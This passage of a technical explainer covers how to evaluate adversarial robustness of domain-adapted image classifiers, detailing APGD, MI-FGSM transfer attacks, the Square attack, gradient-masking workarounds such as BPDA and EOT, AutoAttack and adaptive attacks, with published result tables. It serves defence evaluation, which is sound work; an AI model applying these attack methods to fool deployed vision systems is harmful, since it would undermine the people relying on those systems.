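The first condition detects an attack that keeps overshooting, and the second detects one that cycles, raising the loss on most steps without exceeding its previous best. After each halving, APGD resumes from the image with the highest loss so far. In the one-pixel example, an attack jumping between 0 and 2 never raises the loss, so the first condition applies. Halving the step size to 1 then takes the attack to the peak, if we ignore momentum.

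The first checkpoint comes at 22% of the $N$ iterations, and each following interval is three percentage points shorter than the one before, down to a minimum of 6%. For 100 iterations, the checkpoints are at steps 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99. With a budget of 3, APGD takes 22 steps of size 6 and halves the step size to 3 if at most 16 of them raised the loss. If it also halves the step size at each of the next six checkpoints, the step size falls to about 0.05. APGD uses the early steps to search the whole allowed range for a promising region and the later ones to find the highest loss within it.

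APGD also has a momentum term, which combines 75% of the new step with 25% of the image's previous movement, whereas MI-FGSM adds up past gradients. Croce and Hein included it to keep some influence from earlier steps while the step size is still very large.

APGD was compared with six versions of PGD, using step sizes of $\varepsilon/10$, $\varepsilon/4$ and $2\varepsilon$, each with and without momentum, on 43 models trained for robustness in the L-infinity norm. With the cross-entropy loss, APGD was stronger than the best of the six on 32 of the models. Most of the exceptions were models with gradient masking, where the extreme step size of $2\varepsilon$ worked best. The PGD version that most often gave the lowest accuracy used momentum and a step size of $\varepsilon/4$. Average robust accuracy was 54.84% under this version and 54.00% under APGD.

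APGD's average gain of 0.84 points is small, so a well-chosen fixed step size is nearly as good on most models. Its main advantage is that it removes the risk of choosing a bad step size, a mistake that reduced the attack's success by more than a third in *RAID*. The method has changed little since 2020, and *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026) describes it with the same halving rule and 75% threshold.

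To check APGD's convergence by plotting accuracy against the number of iterations, evaluators need a separate run for each point, unlike with ordinary PGD. APGD's checkpoints scale with the total number of iterations $N$, so the first 25 steps of a 100-step run are not the same as a 25-step run. In Croce and Hein's experiments, runs with more iterations raised the loss more slowly at first but reached a higher final loss.

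### Raising the number of steps until accuracy stops falling

A comparison between defences needs an attack that has converged on all of them. With ordinary PGD, an evaluator can find suitable settings as follows:

1. Start with 20 steps of size $\varepsilon/4$ from a random point. The reach is then $5\varepsilon$, well above the $2\varepsilon$ that a random start requires.
2. Check the prediction at every step, and count an image as misclassified from the first failure on.
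3. Double the number of steps for every method until a doubling lowers none of the accuracies by more than a fixed tolerance, such as half a point.
4. Repeat the attack with a smaller and a larger step size and with a few random restarts. If any accuracy falls by more than the tolerance, return to step 3 with the stronger settings.
5. Run the final attack on every method, and report its step size, number of steps, starting point and number of restarts along with the results.

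Stopping as soon as the accuracy of the evaluator's own method levels off would bias the comparison. In the results of Awais and colleagues, RFA's accuracy barely changes after 20 steps, but stopping there would overstate the accuracy of robust pre-training by at least 3.5 points. With a tolerance of half a point, even 100 steps are not enough for robust pre-training, which still loses 0.9 points in the last doubling. More steps would not change the ranking, since RFA leads by 15.4 points, but they would be needed to compare two defences only one point apart.

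Long attacks on a large dataset take a lot of compute. Running 100 steps on the 55,388 COCO photographs in VisDA takes about 5.5 million forward and backward passes for each model. Dropping images once the model misclassifies them avoids most of these passes for weak models, because ten steps already fool the undefended baseline on 88% of the photographs. The evaluator can also choose the settings on a random sample of the images and then run the final attack once on the full set. Croce and Hein needed only 1,000 test images to compare step sizes.

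## What the black-box attack adds

A white-box attack depends on the tested model's own gradients, however many steps it takes, while a black-box attack has to find damaging input changes without them. An evaluator can use black-box accuracies to catch a white-box attack that has failed, but they are a poor measure of an adapted model's robustness.

### From the surrogate to the tested model

A transfer-based black-box attack takes four steps:

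1. The attacker trains a surrogate model for the same categories on similar data, or downloads one.
2. The attacker runs a white-box attack on the surrogate, using its gradients and staying within the perturbation budget.
3. The attacker gives the altered images to the tested model.
4. The evaluator counts how many of them the tested model still classifies correctly.

*Defense That Attacks* (Awad, Mohamed and Gomaa, 2025) studies a strict version in which the attacker sends no queries to the tested model while making the images. Dong and colleagues explain that the method works because networks trained for the same task learn similar boundaries between categories. The boundaries differ somewhat, so a change that pushes an image across the surrogate's boundary may leave it on the correct side of the tested model's.

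### Why evaluators use MI-FGSM

The usual attack for the second step is MI-FGSM, because of an experiment from 2017. Dong and colleagues attacked four ordinarily trained ImageNet networks with a budget of 16 and applied each set of altered images to the other networks. They also tried the images on three networks with a form of adversarial training. These are success rates in per cent, averaged over the pairs of networks:

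| Attack | On the surrogate itself | On other ordinarily trained networks | On adversarially trained networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 65.4 | 28.6 | 10.6 |
| I-FGSM | 99.5 | 24.2 | 7.0 |
| MI-FGSM | 99.5 | 52.4 | 17.0 |

I-FGSM fools the surrogate almost every time, but its adversarial examples fool other networks less often than FGSM's do. Its success on those networks fell as the number of steps grew. Dong and colleagues compare this to overfitting, since an iterative attack can settle into a small region that only the surrogate misclassifies. Momentum keeps successive steps pointing in similar directions, which may carry the image past such regions.

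They also mention a simpler explanation. At a step size of $\varepsilon/T$, an attack that keeps its direction uses more of its budget, and larger changes fool other networks more often. The FGSM results also fit, because FGSM always uses the full budget. The experiment does not separate the two effects, so some of momentum's advantage may come from I-FGSM leaving part of its budget unused.

Attacking several surrogates at once raises the success rate further. When Dong and colleagues ran MI-FGSM on the averaged output scores of three networks, the attack fooled a fourth network, Inception v3, on 87.9% of images, compared with 69.8% for the best single surrogate.

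MI-FGSM is no longer the strongest choice. *RobustBlack* (Djilani, Ghamizi and Cordy, 2024) compared it with later attacks from the same surrogate. MI-FGSM fooled an undefended ResNet-50 on 88.8% of images and an adversarially trained one on 10.5%, while LGV, which samples many variants of the surrogate's weights, reached 99.7% and 15.2%. *Optimizing the Adversarial Perturbation with a Momentum-based Adaptive Matrix* (2025) lists several newer momentum attacks and reports that its own adaptive version of MI-FGSM has a higher average success rate than the original on every model tested. MI-FGSM is still useful for comparisons with older results.

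### ARTUDA's black-box results

For their black-box test, Lo and Patel used MI-FGSM to craft adversarial examples on a surrogate model, a naturally trained DANN with a ResNet-18. They then tested these examples on the twelve ResNet-50 DANNs from their white-box tests. The last column below shows black-box accuracy divided by clean accuracy, and all figures are in per cent.

| Task | Training | Clean | White-box MI-FGSM | Black-box | Share of clean accuracy kept |
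|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VisDA-2017 | Natural | 73.2 | 0.5 | 58.3 | 80 |
| | PGD-AT | 60.5 | 22.7 | 59.1 | 98 |
| | TRADES | 64.0 | 31.2 | 62.6 | 98 |
| | ARTUDA | 65.5 | 45.0 | 65.1 | 99 |
| Office-31, DSLR to Webcam | Natural | 98.0 | 0.6 | 95.0 | 97 |
| | PGD-AT | 95.3 | 66.5 | 95.3 | 100 |
| | TRADES | 88.4 | 67.0 | 88.2 | 100 |
| | ARTUDA | 96.5 | 92.5 | 96.5 | 100 |
| Office-Home, Art to Clipart | Natural | 54.5 | 2.8 | 53.1 | 97 |
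| | PGD-AT | 42.5 | 35.8 | 43.0 | 101 |
| | TRADES | 49.3 | 41.6 | 49.4 | 100 |
| | ARTUDA | 54.0 | 39.9 | 53.9 | 100 |

ARTUDA has the highest black-box accuracy on all three tasks, which Lo and Patel present as the best black-box robustness. But none of the nine defended models loses more than 1.4 points under the attack, so their black-box accuracies mostly reflect their clean accuracies and rank the three defences in the same order on every task. On Office-Home, ARTUDA leads TRADES by 4.5 points under the black-box attack and by 4.7 on clean images, but TRADES leads under white-box MI-FGSM.

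Black-box results can make a defence look harmful. On Office-31, the undefended model scores 95.0% under the black-box attack and TRADES scores 88.2%, but under white-box MI-FGSM they score 0.6% and 67.0%. Lo and Patel note that the older defences sometimes score below the undefended model in the black-box test because their clean accuracy is lower. Higher clean accuracy can likewise explain ARTUDA's lead over those defences.

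The undefended VisDA model is the one clear exception, keeping only 80% of its clean accuracy. Some of the contrast with the defended models is probably due to the surrogate, which had the same natural training as the undefended model. *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks* (2018) warns that the success of a transfer-based black-box attack depends heavily on how similar the surrogate and target are, so a defended model can look robust simply because its weaknesses differ from the surrogate's.

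The attack was also weak because Lo and Patel's default settings limit it to three steps and a budget of 3, less than a fifth of the budget Dong and colleagues used. Dong and colleagues found that success on other networks grows roughly in proportion to the budget.

Experiments on ordinary ImageNet classifiers suggest that almost any adversarially trained model would keep 98% or more of its accuracy in such a test. Djilani and colleagues attacked three adversarially trained ResNets at 4/255. MI-FGSM, using a naturally trained surrogate, succeeded on 1.3% to 1.7% of the images, while AutoAttack, with full access to the models, succeeded on 43% to 51%.

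### Black-box accuracy above clean accuracy

On Office-Home, PGD-AT classifies 43.0% of the attacked images correctly but only 42.5% of the clean ones, a difference of about 22 of 4,365 images. For a model unlike the surrogate, the attacked images are close to randomly perturbed ones, so a few correct predictions become wrong and a few wrong ones become correct. If the attack made 38 correct predictions wrong and 60 wrong ones correct, for example, the model would classify 22 more images correctly.

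The gain disappears if the model must also classify the clean image correctly, as also happens with pseudo-label attacks. The share of initially correct predictions that the attack turns into errors is more informative because it depends much less on clean accuracy. That share is at least 20% for the undefended VisDA model. For PGD-AT on Office-Home, it could be zero or any higher value, because the published accuracies give only the net effect.

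### A check on the white-box attack

An attacker with the tested model's weights can do everything an attacker without them can do, including training a surrogate. At the same budget, the strongest white-box attack must therefore lower accuracy at least as much as any black-box attack. If a black-box attack lowers accuracy more than the white-box attack used in the test, the white-box attack has missed perturbations that cause misclassification. The cause may be a coding error, a bad step size or gradient masking.

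Lo and Patel include this comparison among their sanity checks, and all twelve of their models pass it. Even one-step FGSM, their weakest white-box attack, lowers every model's accuracy more than the black-box attack does. The smallest gap is 1.3 points, for ARTUDA on Office-31.

Passing the check proves little when the black-box attack is this weak. Suppose a faulty PGD attack left ARTUDA with 60% accuracy on VisDA instead of 44.3%. That is still below the black-box accuracy of 65.1%, so the check would not detect the fault. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* states that robustness to white-box attacks implies robustness to black-box attacks, but not the reverse.

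Comparing the results image by image makes the check more sensitive. Suppose PGD leaves 440 of 1,000 images correctly classified and the black-box attack leaves 650. The totals look fine, but if the model misclassifies five of the 440 under the black-box attack, PGD missed a successful perturbation for each. The evaluator should then lower robust accuracy from 44.0% to 43.5% and find out why PGD failed on those images. A few such misses are normal for an imperfect attack, but many suggest a serious fault.

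### Naturally or adversarially trained surrogates

A stronger surrogate makes the check harder to pass, and the best choice depends on the tested model. In December 2025, Awad and colleagues reported that adversarially trained surrogates produce changes that fool other models more often. They attacked four small network architectures, each in a naturally trained and an adversarially trained version, and applied the images to eight larger networks of each kind. The attack was MIG, a momentum method that averages gradients along a path from a black image to the real one, with a budget of 16. The tested models' average accuracies on 2,000 ImageNet images, in per cent, were:

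| Surrogate | Adversarially trained tested models | Naturally trained tested models |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarially trained | 13.2 | 26.6 |
| Naturally trained | 48.1 | 32.9 |

Comparisons within a column are fair because the tested models are the same. Switching to adversarially trained surrogates lowered the accuracy of adversarially trained models by 34.9 points and that of naturally trained models by 6.3 points. Awad and colleagues also compare across the top row and conclude that adversarially trained models are especially vulnerable to one another. This conclusion is less certain because adversarial training usually lowers clean accuracy, and they report accuracy under attack rather than the share of correct predictions lost.

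At a smaller perturbation budget, robust surrogates help only against robust models. Djilani and colleagues found that, at 4/255, they raised attack success against robust models by about six percentage points on average but lowered it by 35 points against an undefended ResNet-50. For one attack, GHOST, using a robust surrogate raised the success rate from 0.5% to 8.2% on Swin-L, a robust network, and lowered it from 49.4% to 18.0% on the undefended ResNet-50. This is probably because a robust surrogate withstands many changes of 4/255, which leaves the attacker fewer successful ones to transfer. At 16/255, few surrogates withstand the attack.

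Lo and Patel's budget of 3 is much closer to the one Djilani and colleagues used. Lo and Patel's naturally trained surrogate was therefore probably a good choice for the undefended models but a poor one for PGD-AT, TRADES and ARTUDA. With an adversarially trained surrogate, the defended models might well have lost several more points.

An evaluator comparing several defences can test this with little extra computation, because each defended model can serve as a surrogate for the others. The white-box MI-FGSM images for all the models already exist, so the test adds only one forward pass per image for each surrogate-target pair. With four models, each is tested on three sets of images in addition to its own.

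### How the Square attack works

Query-based attacks need no surrogate. The attacker instead sends altered images to the tested model and uses its outputs to decide what to try next. Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues (2019), in *Square Attack*, introduced the version that later became part of AutoAttack. It needs the model's score for every category and tries to lower the margin

$$L = f_y(x) - \max_{k\neq y} f_k(x)$$

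where $f_y$ is the score of the correct category and the other term is the highest score among the rest. The model misclassifies the image once the margin falls below zero. For the L-infinity norm, the attack proceeds as follows:

1. Cover the image with vertical stripes one pixel wide. In each stripe, shift each colour channel by $+\varepsilon$ or $-\varepsilon$ at random.
2. Choose a square at a random position and, for each colour channel, set the change inside it to $+\varepsilon$ or $-\varepsilon$ at random.
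3. Query the model with the new image. Keep the square if the margin has fallen, and otherwise discard it.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the model gives a wrong answer or the queries run out.

If the score is 5.0 for "mug" and 3.8 for "bucket", the margin is 1.2. The attack keeps a square that lowers the margin to 1.0 and discards one that raises it to 1.3. The squares shrink on a fixed schedule, much as APGD reduces its step size. For a 224 by 224 pixel image and 10,000 queries, their sides shrink from 50 pixels to 3.

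The squares suit convolutional networks, which scan an image with small square filters, because a square fully contains the most filter positions for a given number of changed pixels. Against an undefended ResNet-50 with a budget of 0.05 on the scale of 0 to 1, Andriushchenko and colleagues needed 73 queries on average. Scattering the same number of changed pixels at random raised the average to 339.

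Square's results don't depend on how closely a surrogate resembles the tested model, so it gives a fairer comparison between defences than a transfer-based black-box attack does. It is also much stronger against robust models. On the adversarially trained ResNet-50 of Djilani and colleagues, Square succeeded on 16.1% of images, compared with 1.7% for MI-FGSM through a surrogate. AutoAttack succeeded on 43.8%, so Square still misses many of the model's vulnerabilities.

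Square has a good record as a check on white-box attacks. Croce and Hein report accuracies under each part of AutoAttack for 28 CIFAR-10 models trained for L-infinity robustness. On seven of them, accuracy was lower under Square than under APGD with the cross-entropy loss, so an evaluator who ran both would have seen clearly that this APGD attack overestimated robustness. On one of the seven, accuracy was 20.4% under Square and at least 32.3% under each of the three gradient-based attacks.

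Square can also fail to show that a gradient-based attack has overestimated robustness. On another of the 28 models, accuracy was 59.1% under APGD with cross-entropy and 64.2% under Square, so comparing the two did not reveal the problem. Accuracy fell to 29.4% when an image counted as robust only if it survived all four attacks.

Lo and Patel did not run a query-based attack on their adapted models. The main obstacle is computation, because each image that survives the attack uses the full query limit, which is 5,000 in AutoAttack. Testing all 55,388 of VisDA's COCO photographs could therefore take 277 million forward passes per model. A random sample of 1,000 photographs is enough to reveal a large failure of the white-box attack, and it needs at most five million passes.

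## Gradient masking and stronger attacks

A model can withstand FGSM, PGD and MI-FGSM without being robust if its gradients do not lead these attacks to the adversarial examples within the perturbation budget. More steps and restarts do little to overcome this gradient masking, so the evaluator needs attacks that use a different loss, no gradients, or knowledge of the specific defence.

### Shattered, stochastic and vanishing gradients

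Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, examined nine defences from one machine-learning conference, all presented as robust to white-box attacks. Seven relied on gradient masking, and they broke six of these completely and the seventh partially. The other two were forms of adversarial training, and their claimed accuracies held up. Athalye and colleagues use the term "obfuscated gradients" for masking that follows from the way a defence is built, and they distinguish three causes.

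A shattered gradient is missing or wrong, often because part of the model is not differentiable. One defence, thermometer encoding, turns each pixel value into a row of ones and zeros. With ten levels, a value of 0.66 becomes six ones followed by four zeros. Raising the value to 0.69 doesn't change the code, so the derivative there is zero, but the code changes abruptly just above 0.7. The defence's developers wrote a special attack for the encoded images, which reduced accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 50% at a budget of 0.031, or about 8/255.

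Athalye and colleagues reduced that to 0% with Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation (BPDA). The attacker runs the image through the real model but, during backpropagation, replaces the troublesome part with a smooth function that has similar outputs. If a preprocessing step $g$ barely changes the image, so that $g(x)\approx x$, the attacker can treat its derivative as 1:

$$\nabla_x f(g(x)) \approx \nabla_u f(u)\Big|_{u=g(x)}$$

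The developers also combined thermometer encoding with adversarial training and reported 80% accuracy. BPDA lowered this to 30%, which is below the roughly 50% that adversarial training achieves without the encoding. The combination probably did worse because the developers produced the training images with their own weak attack, so the model never learned to resist stronger ones.

Stochastic gradients come from defences that make random choices at test time. A gradient computed for one random choice may be a poor guide to the next. The remedy is Expectation over Transformation (EOT), which averages the gradient over $n$ random draws $r_i$ before each step:

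$$\bar{g} = \frac{g_1 + g_2 + \dots + g_n}{n}$$

where $g_i$ is the gradient of the loss for draw $r_i$.

One such defence switches off neurons at random, and its developers tested it only with a single gradient step. An attack that averaged ten gradients per step reduced its accuracy to 0% at a budget of 0.031. Another defence resizes and pads each image at random. Its accuracy was 32.8% under its developers' strongest attack, and they considered an attack over many more random patterns computationally impossible. EOT reduced accuracy to 0.0%, even though Athalye and colleagues counted an attack as successful only if the model misclassified the image in all ten random draws.

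Vanishing and exploding gradients arise when a defence runs the image through a long chain of computations. If each of 50 stages multiplies the gradient by 0.1, the result is $10^{-50}$, which single-precision arithmetic rounds to zero. PixelDefend, for example, uses a generative model to move each image towards a more probable one before classifying it. Its developers claimed 46% accuracy and thought it impractical to backpropagate through the whole process. BPDA avoids that computation and reduced accuracy to 9%. If an image-cleaning step leaves some images unchanged, the attacker can also search only among those images and leave the step out of the gradient calculation.

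Defences such as ARTUDA and RFA change how a network is trained and add no random or non-differentiable parts at test time, so they are unlikely to mask gradients by design. However, training can also produce a network whose gradients are useless to an attacker.

### How a saturated softmax hides the gradient

Networks turn their category scores $z_i$, also called logits, into probabilities $p_i$ with the softmax function, $p_i = e^{z_i}/\sum_j e^{z_j}$. The gradient of the cross-entropy loss for an image of category $y$ is then

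$$\nabla_x L = (p_y-1)\,\nabla_x z_y + \sum_{i\neq y} p_i\,\nabla_x z_i$$

When the model gives the correct class a probability $p_y$ close to 1, every other $p_i$ is close to 0, so all the terms are nearly zero.

Suppose that changing one pixel value by $\delta$ gives a picture of a mug the scores $2-\delta$ for "mug", $1+\delta$ for "bucket" and 0 for "bowl". The model answers "bucket" as soon as $\delta$ exceeds 0.5, so with a budget of 1 it is not robust on this image. Multiplying all three scores by the same positive number changes neither the prediction nor the point at which it flips. It does change the gradient of the cross-entropy loss at the clean image:

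| Scores multiplied by | Probability of "mug" | Cross-entropy gradient | DLR gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.665 | 0.58 | 0.75 |
| 10 | 0.99995 | 0.0009 | 0.75 |
| 200 | 1 | 0 | 0.75 |

A gradient as small as 0.0009 does not hinder FGSM or PGD, because they use only its sign. In the last row, however, the probability of "bucket" is $e^{-200}$, or about $10^{-87}$, which is too small for single precision, so the computed gradient is exactly zero. An attack that starts at the clean image then does not move, and MI-FGSM would have to divide zero by zero. PGD could still succeed from a random start close enough to the flipping point, but a random start rarely helps in a real image with thousands of pixels.

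Croce and Hein found this problem in a published CIFAR-10 network, whose gradient was zero for almost every pixel value. Dividing the network's scores by a constant before the attack restored the gradient and made PGD much more effective. Without that correction, APGD with cross-entropy lowered accuracy only from 81.3% on clean images to 79.7%. AutoAttack lowered it to 40.2%.

The last column of the table uses the loss that Croce and Hein designed to avoid this, the Difference of Logits Ratio (DLR):

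$$\mathrm{DLR} = \frac{m - z_y}{z_{(1)} - z_{(3)}}$$

Here $m$ is the highest score of any wrong category, and $z_{(1)}$ and $z_{(3)}$ are the highest and third-highest scores overall. Multiplying every score by $c>0$ multiplies the numerator and the denominator by $c$, so $c$ cancels. Adding a constant to every score has no effect either, because both are differences between scores. In the mug example, the loss at the clean image is $(1-2)/(2-0) = -0.5$, and with scores of 400, 200 and 0 it is $-200/400$, again −0.5.

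Cross-entropy can also be higher for a perturbation that leaves the prediction correct than for one that makes it wrong. The DLR loss avoids this weakness too, because it is positive only when the prediction is wrong.

### Five sanity checks and ARTUDA's results

An evaluator can look for symptoms of gradient masking without knowing its cause. Athalye and colleagues describe five, which are the basis for Lo and Patel's appendix on ARTUDA's evaluation. Each row below gives the result a working attack should produce.

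| Expected result | Lo and Patel's result |
|---|---|
| Iterative attacks lower accuracy more than one-step attacks | True of all twelve models, by at least 2.7 points |
| White-box attacks lower accuracy more than black-box attacks | True of all twelve models |
| An unbounded attack leaves no accuracy | 0.0% on all three datasets |
| Larger budgets make the attack more successful | Accuracy falls as the budget grows |
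| Random sampling does not find damaging changes that the gradient attack missed | Not among the reported checks |

For random sampling, Athalye and colleagues suggest 100,000 or more points around each image, and *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* suggests at least 10,000. Even the smaller number requires five million forward passes for 500 images. Random sampling is also a very inefficient way to search an image with 150,528 values, so it would expose only a badly broken gradient attack. Lo and Patel did not run this check, which is a minor gap in their evaluation.

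The lack of a query-based attack such as Square matters more, because the same checklist recommends gradient-free attacks mainly to test for gradient masking. According to the checklist, satisfying all of its items doesn't prove that a defence works, since completely ineffective defences that satisfy them probably exist.

### Masking that the checks can miss

Naseer, Khan and colleagues (2022), in *Guidance Through Surrogate*, argued that some well-known defences mask their gradients even though they generally pass Athalye and colleagues' checks. They attributed the masking to label smoothing, which trains the model to give the correct category a probability below 1 and spread the remainder over the others.

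Mask-AT is a deliberately misleading defence built to isolate the effect. It adds large random noise to each training image, takes one FGSM step, and trains on the result with smoothed labels. Without smoothing, 20 steps of PGD reduced the model's accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 0%. With the same amount of noise and strong smoothing, accuracy under the same attack rose to about 75%.

Naseer and colleagues then designed an attack that takes guidance from a surrogate model whose gradients are not masked. Each step still uses the tested model's gradient, but the loss also rewards changes that make the tested model's output resemble the surrogate's output on the attacked image. These are accuracies in per cent for larger CIFAR-10 networks at a budget of 8/255, all trained with label smoothing:

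| Training | Clean | PGD-10 | PGD-100 | Guided attack, 50 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD-AT | 86.2 | 49.3 | 46.8 | 44.7 |
| TRADES | 86.0 | 54.3 | 53.1 | 51.9 |
| Feature scattering | 90.0 | 70.9 | 68.6 | 40.9 |
| Mask-AT | 93.4 | 75.1 | 72.9 | 29.7 |

Feature scattering, a form of adversarial training, looks far more robust than TRADES under PGD but is less robust under the guided attack. Increasing PGD from 10 to 100 steps lowers its accuracy by only 2.3 points, about as much as for PGD-AT, so a convergence test would not have exposed the weakness. On CIFAR-100, its accuracy was 42.0% under 100-step PGD and 1.1% under the guided attack.

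The objection depends partly on which black-box attack the evaluator chooses. Naseer and colleagues also ran Square on the same feature-scattering models, and it reduced accuracy to 59.1% on CIFAR-10 and 24.7% on CIFAR-100, well below the accuracies under PGD. Both models therefore fail the comparison between white-box and black-box attacks when Square is the black-box attack, but they could have passed with a weaker one.

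Label smoothing is relevant to ARTUDA because ARTUDA also trains on soft targets, which are the model's own outputs on clean images. Naseer and colleagues found that the masking shrank considerably when they trained on ten-step attacks instead of one-step attacks. Lo and Patel trained the final ARTUDA models on three-step attacks, which fall between the two. It is therefore reasonable to test ARTUDA for masking, although none of its published results point to it.

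### The four attacks in AutoAttack

Croce and Hein assembled AutoAttack so that evaluators could run several different attacks without tuning any of them. An image counts as robust only if it survives all four:

1. APGD on the cross-entropy loss, which adapts its own step size, with 100 iterations.
2. APGD on a targeted version of the DLR loss, with 100 iterations for each of nine target categories.
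3. FAB, a search for the smallest change that flips the prediction, also with 100 iterations for each of nine targets.
4. Square, with up to 5,000 queries.

The targeted DLR loss replaces the highest wrong score with the score $z_t$ of one chosen category:

$$\mathrm{DLR}_t = \frac{z_t - z_y}{z_{(1)} - \tfrac{1}{2}\big(z_{(3)} + z_{(4)}\big)}$$

The nine targets are the wrong categories with the highest scores on the clean image. Trying them one at a time prevents the attack from spending all its steps on whichever wrong category is closest at the start. On CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, the targeted version gave lower accuracy than the untargeted one on 35 of 36 models, and in one case the difference was 12.5 points. Nine targets cover every wrong category on CIFAR-10, but on the adaptation benchmarks they cover only 9 of 11 for VisDA and 9 of 64 for Office-Home.

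FAB estimates how far an image is from the boundary between the correct category and a target category. Suppose the score for "mug" exceeds the score for "bucket" by 1.0, and the absolute values of the gradient of that difference add up to 400. If the scores were linear, changing every pixel value by 1.0/400 = 0.0025 in the right direction, or about 0.6 on the scale of 0 to 255, would make them equal. FAB changes the image according to this estimate, recomputes the estimate at the new point, and repeats. The attack succeeds if the smallest change it finds that causes a misclassification is within the budget. FAB uses gradients of the scores themselves, so a saturated softmax does not stop it.

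### The 2020 re-evaluation

Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 published deterministic models. For 48 of them, it found a lower robust accuracy than the original paper had reported. The reduction was more than 10 percentage points for 13 models and more than 30 points for eight. The result for the remaining model differed by 0.03 points, and its developers had used a much more computationally intensive version of PGD with 180 restarts and 200 iterations.

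Four of the CIFAR-10 models show how differently the attacks can behave. The figures are accuracies in per cent at a budget of about 8/255.

| Defence | Clean | Reported | APGD, cross-entropy | APGD, DLR | FAB | Square | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD-AT | 87.1 | 47.0 | 44.8 | 44.3 | 44.8 | 53.1 | 44.0 |
| TRADES | 84.9 | 56.4 | 55.3 | 53.1 | 53.5 | 59.4 | 53.1 |
| Feature scattering | 90.0 | 60.6 | 64.4 | 37.3 | 38.5 | 59.1 | 36.6 |
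| k-Winners-Take-All | 79.3 | 52.4 | 40.0 | 32.3 | 79.3 | 20.4 | 18.5 |

PGD-AT and TRADES lost about three points each, and the three gradient attacks give nearly the same results on them. Feature scattering lost 24 points. AutoAttack reduced its accuracy to 36.6%, lower than the 40.9% left by the guided attack of Naseer and colleagues. Both attacks were apparently run on the same network, since the accuracies under FAB and Square match exactly. AutoAttack can therefore reveal masking that PGD does not.

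k-Winners-Take-All keeps only the largest outputs in each layer and sets the others to zero. A tiny change to the image can alter which outputs survive, so the gradient says little about what happens a short distance away. FAB did not fool this network on a single additional image, whereas Square, which uses no gradients, removed most of its accuracy.

No single attack was reliable on every model. Compared with the best of the four attacks, APGD with cross-entropy overestimated robust accuracy by up to 89 points, Square by up to 70 and FAB by up to 59. APGD with the DLR loss never overestimated it by more than 12 points, so it is the most useful addition for an evaluator who has run only ordinary PGD and can run only one more attack.

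Croce and Hein also tested randomised defences, using EOT with 20 gradients per step. All nine results were lower than the published ones, seven of them by more than 10 points. They recommend AutoAttack as a minimum test for new defences but do not claim that it finds every weakness.

### Adaptive attacks

An adaptive attack is one that the evaluator designs after the defence is complete, using full knowledge of how it works and staying within the threat model. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) studied thirteen defences from leading conferences. Almost all of the developers had already attempted an adaptive evaluation, but Tramèr and colleagues broke every defence and reduced the accuracy of most to that of an undefended or baseline model.

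Some developers had reused an attack that broke an earlier defence without adapting it to their own. Others had maximised a loss that poorly represented misclassification, so even a perfect search could have failed. The successful attacks were simpler than the ones they replaced. In most cases the researchers read the paper and the code, formed a hypothesis about why the original attack had failed, wrote a loss that was easier to optimise, and revised it after each attempt. No single attack would have worked on all thirteen defences, and the researchers concluded that nobody can automate this work.

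It is also slow if the developers have not published their code. According to *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, Athalye and colleagues spent five times as long rebuilding the defences in their study as attacking them. The checklist therefore includes releasing both the code and the trained model.

### A front end that resisted AutoAttack's gradient attacks

Boytsov, Joshi and Condessa (2024), in *A Curious Case of Remarkable Resilience to Gradient Attacks*, found a defence that shows why an automatic test is not enough. They placed a small image-denoising front end before an ordinary classifier. They kept the classifier's weights fixed and trained the front end adversarially for at most one epoch, at a learning rate of around one millionth. The combined network was fully differentiable and nearly as accurate as before on clean images.

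The front end changed images so little that an attacker could ignore it. Boytsov and colleagues' adaptive attack was a form of BPDA that ran PGD with the gradient of the classifier alone. The accuracies below are percentages from samples of 500 CIFAR-10 images and 200 ImageNet images. ViT is a vision transformer, a newer type of image network.

| Classifier with front end | Clean | PGD, 50 steps | APGD and FAB | Square | Adaptive PGD |
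|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 91 | 88 | 75 | 1 | 0 |
| ViT, CIFAR-10 | 97 | 96 | 85 | 1 | 0 |
| ResNet-18, ImageNet | 70 | 68 | 28 | 2 | 0 |
| ViT, ImageNet | 82 | 79 | 48 | 21 | 0 |

The sanity checks detect this defence. Square lowers accuracy far more than the gradient attacks do, and in a separate test on CIFAR-10, accuracy stayed above zero even when the attacker could change pixels without limit. The standard version of AutoAttack includes Square, so it also gives a low accuracy for most of these models.

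Boytsov and colleagues trained three such networks and picked one at random for every query, which removed that safeguard by making it hard to measure whether a change made by Square helped. When the underlying classifiers were also adversarially trained with a budget of 2/255, accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 90.8% under AutoAttack's gradient attacks with EOT, followed by Square. Adversarial images crafted on the classifiers without their front ends reduced accuracy to 18.2%.

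AutoAttack failed when a defence combined masked gradients with random choices. Randomness alone did not cause the failure. Three adversarially trained networks of different types, combined in the same way but without front ends, had at most 47% accuracy under AutoAttack, slightly below the average of the individual networks under PGD.

This mistake is easy to make with AutoAttack. Its version for randomised models contains only gradient attacks, and its standard version prints an easily missed warning when run on a randomised model. A model can also be randomised by accident, because a network left in training mode may keep switching off neurons at random.

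RobustBench, a public leaderboard founded in 2021, ranks defences by their accuracy under AutoAttack. Boytsov and colleagues noted in 2024 that the leaderboard does not accept randomised models, which excludes defences like their ensemble. Evaluators who run AutoAttack themselves are not bound by this rule and can run it on randomised models.

### Designing an adaptive attack for an adapted model

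The models tested for ARTUDA, RFA and similar defences are ordinary networks, so the attacker has no front end to bypass and no randomness to average over. An adaptive attack would mainly need a better loss or starting point.

One candidate is the feature-matching attack, which Tramèr and colleagues found effective against defences that try to detect adversarial examples. The attacker chooses an image from another category and changes the test image until an inner layer responds to both in nearly the same way. For an adapted model with feature extractor $F$, the attacker could solve

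$$\min_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}\;\big\|F(x_t+\delta)-F(x_s)\big\|_2^2$$

where $x_t$ is a target photograph of a mug and $x_s$ is a labelled source image of a bucket. Domain adaptation makes the features of the two domains similar, so source images should work well as guides. This attack doesn't use the softmax or the cross-entropy loss, so saturated probabilities would not affect it.

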